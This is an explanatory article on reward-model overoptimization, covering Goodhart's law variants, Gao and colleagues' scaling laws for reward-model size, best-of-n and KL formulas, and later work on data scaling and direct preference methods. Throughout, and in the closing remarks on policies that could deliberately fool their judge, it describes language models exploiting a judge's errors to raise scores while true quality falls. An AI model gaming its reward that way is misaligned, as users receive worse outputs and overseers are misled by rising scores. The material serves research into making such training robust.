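# Whether larger and more capable reward models and judges resist overoptimization

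## What overoptimization is and how resistance to it is measured

Developers of large language models often train a model, or choose among its outputs, to get high scores from a second model that stands in for human judgment. At first, outputs that score higher are also better, but past some point the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Since the scoring model is usually a language model too, developers can make it larger, train it on more human judgments, or have it reason in writing before it scores. How far these changes help is an open question. They might delay the decline in quality, make it more gradual, or prevent it.

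The policy is the language model being optimized. A judge is any model that scores or compares outputs. A reward model is a judge that gives each output a number and is trained on preference comparisons, which label the better of two outputs to the same prompt. The proxy score is the number the policy is optimized to increase. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so experimenters often use the score of a separate reference judge, called the gold score, as a stand-in for true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this method. Optimization pressure is how hard the developer selects or trains for a high proxy score.

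### Optimizing a policy against a judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes how a reward model is usually trained. People see two answers to a prompt and pick one. The developer assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between two hidden scores, through the formula $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If A's score is higher by 1, people pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the whole model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

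Such a judge is an imperfect fit to a finite sample of choices, which are noisy and capture only part of what people want. In *Lecture 9* of his course on this kind of training, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Raters can also pick an output that only appears to do what they intended. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A language model that judges from a written prompt, with no preference training of its own, skips the fitting step but still only estimates what people want.

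The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and n alone sets the optimization pressure.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over and over. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets its strength. The ideal solution to that penalized problem has a simple form:

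$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $r$ the proxy score. The exponential is where the trouble gets in. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that the judge overrates by half a point gains a factor of $e^5$, about 148, over an equally good output that the judge scores correctly.

Both methods move the policy away from where it began, and researchers usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

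$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial policy is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is now than at the start. It is measured in nats, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. If optimization eliminated half of the initial policy's outputs, by probability, and kept the rest in proportion, each remaining output would become twice as likely, and the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

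For best-of-n there is a formula, and the derivation is short. Suppose no two outputs tie. Rank the starting policy's outputs by proxy score and give each its percentile u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at u is $nu^{n-1}$. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so $nu^{n-1}$ is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of outputs at that percentile. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n over the winners. Hence

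$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ten draws give about 1.4 nats, a hundred give 3.6, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10.0. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many draws. The formula doesn't depend on the judge's quality, so any two judges move the policy equally far at the same n, which makes best-of-n convenient for comparing them.

The formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and Mroueh (2024) extended the bound to a wider class of models in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. For example, suppose a model outputs only 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the judge prefers 1. The policy can never get further than 0.69 nats from its start, however many draws one takes,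 while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues give the condition that n² times the probability of the most likely output be far below 1, so at n = 1,000 every output must have a probability far below one in a million. This is plausible for long free-form answers but impossible for yes-or-no answers.

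### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 paper on monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Overoptimization is a case of this in which the regularity is the link between a judge's score and what users want. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy still scores well with the judge on new prompts, but the score is no longer a reliable guide to what users want.

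Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four mechanisms that can break such a connection.

In regressional Goodhart the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and anyone who selects for the sum gets some of each. Imagine a judge with a haphazard taste in phrasing, so that between two equally good answers it favours whichever happens to open with a more fluent sentence. The winner among a thousand draws is then probably a good answer and almost certainly a lucky one. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, an output with a proxy score s above average has an expected quality above average of

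$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise variance is a quarter of the quality variance, a score of 3 predicts a quality of 2.4. The gap between score and expected quality grows with the score, but expected quality never falls, so the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. Gao and colleagues conclude that well-behaved noise alone cannot produce overoptimization in the strict sense, where quality falls. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this gap unavoidable for any inexact measure.

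In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal breaks down completely. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. Suppose that the answers a judge learned from ran from 50 to 400 words, and that the longer one was always better. The judge learns that longer is better at any length. Optimization then pushes the policy to answers of 3,000 words, where the extra length is padding. The judge may have fitted a straight line to a curved relation, or the relation may really change at such lengths because readers give up. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the sharp change makes the extremal form harder to anticipate.

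Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart. Long answers may tend to be good because having a lot of information to convey leads to both length and quality. Training the policy to write longer answers then adds length without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only when someone intervenes on the measure or its causes, and they class errors from merely selecting long answers as regressional or extremal. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to selection, and they expect the effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves.

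Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. For example, a policy capable enough to model its judge might write its wrong answers in an especially fluent and assured style because that style gets them past this particular judge. The original category also includes cases where the person in charge ties an agent's incentives to the measure, as in the (supposedly historical) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Reinforcement learning against a judge looks much like such a bounty, so extremal and adversarial Goodhart are not clearly separate for capable policies.

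A larger judge could reduce some of these forms of overoptimization but not others. If its scores are less noisy, the regressional loss shrinks predictably. The extremal loss depends on how the judge scores outputs unlike any it learned from, and a judge with low error on ordinary answers may still score those outputs badly.

### The old worry and the new hope

The worry about optimizing an imperfect specification of human values is older than language-model judges. *Goodhart's Curse*, a LessWrong article about a term coined by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the problem. Let V be what people truly value and U the measure meant to capture it. Even if U is right on average and overestimates V as often as it underestimates it, a strong optimizer of U will end up where U is too high, because overestimates raise U. Suppose five actions are worth 10 each, which the optimizer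 estimates with a standard deviation of 2, and five are worth −20 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. The search favors options whose value is most uncertain, and a more powerful optimizer searches more options and finds smaller flaws. This can happen without the system being malicious. According to the article, nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. It seems not to apply in the well-behaved case of a normal distribution, where choosing the highest proxy remains the best strategy.

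Language models have given people a reason to hope that specification is the easier part. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Barnett, argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an average person, that more capable models would do this better, and that people could soon query such a model and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". By "adequate" Barnett meant about as good as humans, and he did not claim that a system would care about the values it could report. The corresponding hope for judges is that greater size and ability remove errors faster than optimizers can find them. People dispute whether GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions support that stronger claim.

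### Four meanings of resistance

"Resists overoptimization" can mean at least four things, and a study that measures one of them has usually not measured the rest.

Resistance to overoptimization can mean a later peak, where the peak is the amount of optimization pressure at which the gold score is highest. A developer can optimize further against a judge that peaks at 8 nats than against one that peaks at 4, but the policy at the later peak may be no better. Under best-of-n, n alone determines how far the policy moves from its starting point, so a judge whose scores are mostly noise raises the gold score very slowly and can need a lot of pressure to reach a maximum that is still low.

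Resistance to overoptimization can mean a higher peak in gold score, so that the policy is better at the best stopping point. Developers perhaps care about this most, provided they know when to stop, but real training has no gold score to watch. When policies are trained against two different judges, their gold scores can peak at the same optimization pressure and fall equally steeply afterwards, even though one peak is twice as high as the other.

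A smaller gap between proxy and gold score at equal pressure is a separate kind of resistance, and means that the judge overstates the policy's progress less. Because reward-model scores have no natural zero and judges may use wider or narrower scales, experimenters have to recentre and rescale the scores before subtracting one from the other. Otherwise a judge that scores everything near the middle will seem to overstate progress very little. A large gap does not imply that the gold score falls. Under purely regressional Goodhart, both the gap and the gold score keep rising as pressure increases.

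Policies with equal KL divergence may have undergone different amounts of optimization pressure, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Comparisons between judges are therefore safest when the optimization method stays the same.

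In the most demanding sense, resistance means that no output gets a high proxy score while deserving a low one. Average curves are weak evidence of this. Suppose the judge gives a high score to one disastrous output, which the starting policy would write once in a trillion draws. At n = 60,000, the chance of drawing it is about six in a hundred million, so a best-of-n curve would look the same with or without it. An attacker who edits text step by step towards a higher score might find it quickly. However, ordinary training may never reach an output that an attacker finds.

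All four comparisons treat the gold score as the truth, but in an experiment the gold score comes from another model. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their design, because a mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend is a further source of overoptimization that a gold-score experiment cannot detect. If a larger proxy judge agrees with the gold judge even when the gold judge is wrong, its curves will improve on every measure that uses the gold score, but people reading the outputs may see no improvement.

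## Controlled experiments: the original study of reward-model size

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but nobody had carefully measured how it depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did so in October 2022, using reward models that differed a thousandfold in size. Their models are small by today's standards, but researchers were still building on their experimental design and formulas in 2026.

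### A model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used a gold judge with 6 billion (6B) parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, instead of human raters. Human raters would have needed to make a great many comparisons for each curve, because neighbouring points differ by little, and every new judge would have needed its own curve.

This gold judge first labelled the training data. A policy wrote two answers to a prompt, and the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The gold judge labelled 100,000 comparisons this way, and the researchers used 90,000 to train the proxies and 10,000 to test them. Later, the gold judge also scored the optimized policies' answers. The proxies ranged from 3 million (3M) to 3B parameters. The researchers dropped two smaller ones that did little better than chance. The policies, proxies and gold judge all shared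 the architecture of GPT-3. The policy in the main experiments had 1.2B parameters and had already learned from answers that people wrote.

The labels were cleaner than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score won every time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement among human raters at 60 to 75%. Such clean labels record which answer won but not by how much, so the proxies' raw scores came out on the wrong scale. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale after the experiments, set each judge's average score on the initial policy to 0, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

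For best-of-n they didn't need fresh answers at every n, thanks to a method that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* had described in April 2022. Draw N answers once and rank them by proxy score, with rank 1 for the worst. Among all possible groups of n answers, the answer at rank i wins exactly those groups in which the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

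$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

The average of the gold scores, weighted by these shares, gives the expected gold score of best-of-n, so one batch of draws is enough to compute the whole curve up to n = N.

On a single prompt, the gold score can change abruptly as the number of draws increases. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy of 12M parameters. Among ten draws, the answer the proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred draws to a thousand, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 draws, it was a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The tornado answer is an example of overoptimization, since the proxy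 score rose while the gold score fell. The pothole answer shows a different kind of error. The gold judge scores it above the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer, so the move from sponge to pothole would be measured as a small improvement.

### The two curves and their peaks

Averages over many prompts are much smoother, and Gao and colleagues found that short formulas describe them well. They write the formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Shifting a fair coin to 51% heads gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, and shifting it to 52% gives 0.0008, four times as much for twice the shift. Taking the square root undoes this, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so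 d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

For best-of-n the fitted form is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants α and β differ by judge and optimization method, so an α from best-of-n can't be compared with one from reinforcement learning.

Under best-of-n, a perfect judge would select answers by the gold score itself. If the gold scores of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 10 answers scores 1.54 on average, the best of 100 scores 2.51 and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. Each of these is about 1.3 times d, so the gold score would rise with d in almost a straight line, with β close to zero. If the judge's scores had independent, normally distributed noise (the regressional case), the line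 would be less steep but just as straight.

Gao and colleagues interpret their constants in roughly this way. The proxy score rises almost linearly in d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so a lower β would mean that the judge stays more accurate on answers unlike those it learned from. The interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and different kinds of error may not correspond neatly to the two constants.

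The peaks follow from a little calculus. For best-of-n the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score is back at its starting value when d = α/β, twice as far out, or four times as far in nats. (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum scores prints α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at

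$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

Here the gold score declines more gently after its peak. It returns to its starting value at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when β = 0.2, at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). When β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5, at d = 5 (25 nats). Halving β therefore doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. The number of draws needed to reach the peak rises far more, from about 1,400 to about 200 billion, so no developer would reach the later peak by best-of-n. At 60,000 draws, the policy with the better judge (β = 0.1) would have a gold score of 2.16 and still be improving, while the other would have fallen from 1.25 to 1.16.

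The predicted peak is even more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning, because α/β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Lowering β to 0.25 would put the peak at about 400 nats. A modest error in a fitted β can therefore produce a very large error in the predicted peak, so a developer would need an accurate estimate of β to use the formula to decide when to stop.

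Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. That distance matters in practice because OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. When Coste and colleagues repeated the setup with open models, they stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of GPU time.

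The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. According to the 2023 conference version of the paper, the researchers chose its shape after seeing all the data, then fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right when d is very small. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope, but this version predicted the later part of the curves substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third constant, and the best-fitting power was so small that the curve nearly matched the original formula's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some outside support. It covers methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and the same formula fitted GPT-4's judgments of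 those policies with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

### Larger reward models

To isolate the effect of size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy reward model. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by about the same amount. Under best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. Under reinforcement learning, the same α worked for all the proxies, so only β differed between a reward model of 3M parameters and one of 3B.

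With larger reward models, gold scores peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. Since α and β follow smooth trends, the researchers could also use the formulas to predict the peak gold score for a given size. This is good evidence that scale helps, within the range they tested.

Gao and colleagues had less success with the proxy scores, for which they found no satisfactory formula. The scores looked linear in d, but a linear fit was poor, and extrapolations from low KL came out too low. At large distances, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d and did not bend where the gold score began to fall. A larger reward model lets a developer optimize further before the gold score falls, but it gives no better signal that this point has been reached.

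Reinforcement learning and best-of-n differed less than the KL curves suggest. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the policy from the previous step. The two methods looked similar when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

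### Preference data, test loss and policy size

Larger reward models cost more to run, so developers would like to know whether more data could substitute for size. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons with the proxy fixed at 12M parameters, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of size and data. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The constants α and β did not vary as cleanly with data as with size, and a law for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data came only in 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias.

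Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers measured learning by the loss on held-out comparisons, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A model that always assigns each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average loss across model sizes was 0.686.

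The models were short of distinct comparisons rather than training steps. When Gao and colleagues made four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons, the loss barely changed, reaching 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons takes the same number of steps and lowered the loss to 0.655. Past the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, but they didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to reach it. This might seem surprising, since larger pretrained models often learn a new task from fewer examples. The researchers note that the result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

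They also tested whether reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, size would have no special benefit, and a developer could improve robustness through whichever was cheaper. The researchers plotted held-out loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this hypothesis. Their caution seems right, because a gold score at n = 1,000 covers only the first 6 nats, and two reward models could match there but diverge under further optimization.

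Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in these experiments. This matters because if a more capable policy were better at finding a judge's mistakes, a larger judge would only keep pace with a larger policy. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A repeat with a 3B reward model gave similar results.

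The researchers found this surprising and offered only a tentative explanation. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty updates the initial policy's distribution in light of the reward, and a larger initial policy may model human-written answers more accurately without being better at search. The study compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, which is weak evidence that overoptimization doesn't depend on policy size. Later experiments vary policy size more widely.

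### The KL penalty and fresh reward models

If a better judge is expensive, a developer might instead limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a reward model of 1.2B parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. For that reason, they left the penalty out of all their other runs.

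On this evidence, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak, but it can't raise the peak as a better judge can. Coste and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they optimized against single reward models trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced final quality. Gao and colleagues warn, though, that their own result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also has a built-in restraint that keeps each new version of the policy close to a recent one. That restraint seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

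The remaining option is to replace the judge as the policy moves. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and carry on. The reinforcement learning formula gives a prediction for how much this should help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. A round covers d/k and contributes

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right),$$

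and k such rounds add up to

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

Using k reward models in succession raises the gold score by βd ln k over using one. With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one reward model yields a gold score of 1.2 and four in succession yield 4.0. The gain is proportional to β, so refreshing should help small and fragile reward models most. Refreshing does not change α, so the regressional loss remains.

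The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, although later rounds start from a better policy with less left to improve. It also assumes that distances add up, which would fail if each new judge pushed the policy in a different direction. Finally, it uses the formula at short distances, where it breaks down if the distance is short enough. These assumptions cannot all hold for any number of rounds, because together they imply unlimited improvement. Each round could continue to its own peak and gain βd*, so k rounds would gain k times as much, for any k. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

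In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 7B gold judge, a 410M-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. Overoptimization tended to shrink over four rounds of iterated RLHF. For most methods the gains tailed off after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant tested.

### How far the size trend reaches

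The decline of β is the most encouraging result in the study. It is smooth and looks logarithmic over three orders of magnitude in reward-model size, but it could continue in very different ways beyond that range. The table illustrates two of them with invented values of β, for best-of-n with α = 1. In one, β falls by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size, and in the other it falls by about 26%.

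| Reward-model size | β, equal steps | Peak (nats) | β, equal percentages | Peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 30M | 0.20 | 6.3 | 0.18 | 7.4 |
| 300M | 0.15 | 11 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 3B | 0.10 | 25 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 30B | 0.05 | 100 | 0.07 | 46 |
| 300B | 0 | none | 0.05 | 85 |

The two versions of β differ by at most 0.02 up to 3B parameters, so scattered estimates might not distinguish them. At 300B, overoptimization has disappeared if β falls in equal steps, but has only moved to 85 nats if β falls by equal percentages. The data of Gao and colleagues don't show that β reaches zero at any size. The equal-steps version also can't hold indefinitely. Past 300B it would make β negative, and the gold score would then rise at an increasing rate with d, which even selection by the gold score itself could not achieve for normally distributed scores. The decline must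 therefore flatten at some point, which the study doesn't identify. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) relates the peak gold score to the logarithms of judge size and policy size, and similarly cautions that a close fit to 16 configurations does not establish a universal law.

The trend is also weaker evidence at its upper end, because the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold judge, the same architecture, and training labels from the gold judge itself. The conference version of the paper acknowledges that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold judge in size. Some of the fall in β may therefore come from larger proxies sharing more of the gold judge's mistakes, which the experiment can't detect. A 6B proxy that copied the gold judge exactly would make all the same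 mistakes and show no overoptimization.

The study's evidence also comes almost entirely from one environment, InstructGPT's instruction prompts. The study mentions visually similar results in another, WebGPT, where a model answers questions using a web browser.

Finally, none of the policies used deceptive strategies against the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, but considered it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of them. They wrote that the scaling laws may then break down, perhaps abruptly, and advised caution in extrapolating from their results. A 3B-parameter reward model resisted overoptimization longer than a 3M-parameter one when policies found its errors through sampling or trial and error. They left open how it would fare against a policy that could work out where the errors are.

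## Controlled experiments: more data, noisier labels and several reward models

Additional comparisons help, but their returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how much they help. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, proved it for a simplified model of the problem, and tested it with much larger reward models than Gao and colleagues used in 2022.

### How far more comparisons go

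The gold judge in this experiment has 70B parameters, and the proxies have 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. A 4B policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers paired the answers to each prompt, and the gold judge labelled the resulting 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies for one pass on between 600 comparisons (two prompts' worth) and all 300,000. Then they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

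According to their theorem, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the developer lets the policy move. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

The theorem assumes that every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from one normal distribution, and that a random fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. The starting policy picks among the suitable answers without knowing their scores. In standard deviations of the gold score, no policy can then gain more than

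$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K limits the gain because it limits how far a policy can concentrate its probability. With K nats, the policy can put all its probability on a fraction $e^{-K}$ of the starting policy's outputs, and the best such fraction of a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean. At 8 nats, that fraction is about 1 in 3,000 and the bound is 4 standard deviations. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that the gain is at most K/t + t/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2K}$.

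The number of comparisons, M, limits how good the policy's answers can be. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels carry no information about any others, so the expected value of an unlabelled answer is the average. About 2pM of the labelled answers suit a given prompt. The best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the policy can't expect to do better than that, however it uses the labels.

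Without the fitted constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M from 2.83 to 3.55, or about 25%. The percentage depends on the constants, and if only one answer in a hundred suits a prompt, √ln(pM) rises by 53% over the same range. The upper bound permits the KL budget to grow by ln 100, about 4.6 nats, so under best-of-n a hundred times as many comparisons justify about a hundred times as many draws. The proof that a policy can achieve such gains relies on comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, and in that construction the hundredfold increase adds only 2.3 nats.

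### How well the rule fits

With the 0.6B proxy and clean labels, a straight line in √ln M explains 99.2% of the variation in peak height. A line in √M explains 80.3% and a line in M 57.1%, so the data clearly rule out anything like proportional returns. The evidence for the square root is much weaker, because a line in plain ln M explains 99.0%. If the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. However, the researchers' paired tests favour the square root for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with clean labels.

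The choice between ln M and √ln M matters mostly for extrapolation. Suppose a developer has gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and wants the same improvement again. It would need 150 million comparisons in total if peaks grow with ln M, or about 1.2 billion if they grow with √ln M.

For the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random, with probabilities based on the difference between the two gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, which is within the usual range of disagreement among human raters. The square-root law still explained 95.1% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy and 96.3% for the 1.7B proxy, though plain ln M did slightly better for the 0.6B proxy. The researchers did not test noisy labels at 4B. In the theorem, noise lowers only the gain that the proof guarantees and leaves the upper bound unchanged. This fits the idea that noisy labels delay the same improvement,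 and that a developer can make up for the noise by collecting more labels.

Aouad and colleagues offer less on the size of the judge. They varied it to check that the law keeps its shape, which it did, and they plot the peaks for all three sizes without discussing how much higher the larger proxies reached. The theorem has no term for size. Language models given only a grading prompt can judge answers fairly well, but the theorem, taken literally, implies that a judge trained on no comparisons is useless, since the bound is zero at M = 0. This discrepancy arises because the theorem assumes that scores are independent. Real answers resemble one another, and a pretrained model can apply what it learns from one to others. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much a larger pretrained judge could learn from the same labels.

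The proof also explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the labels, and optimizing too hard against such an estimate wastes effort without lowering expected quality. The fall after the peak must therefore come from mistakes that trained reward models make. The assumption that scores are normally distributed also leaves out rare, extreme values. The researchers checked the gold scores for four prompts and found them somewhat lopsided, with longer tails on the low side, but the law still fitted.

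The theorem requires choosing the pairs before knowing anything about the scores, so it doesn't cover a developer who collects fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers. The researchers also didn't train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of the proxy score, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The law fitted about as well as it did for best-of-n, but a trained policy can write answers that no sample of 8,192 would contain. The budget rule is also largely untested at the upper end, where ln M is 12.6 nats, because best-of-n stopped at 8.

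More comparisons may not help if they come from the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their data by adding prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of about 116,000 summarization prompts and increased the number of pairs per prompt from one to twenty. Past a million pairs, the 1B reward model overfitted and the policies trained against it got worse.

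### Training on the comparisons directly

Some methods do without a separate reward model. Their starting point is the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x).$$

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put this expression into the usual formula for preferences and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind.

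*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found overoptimization even though these algorithms have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

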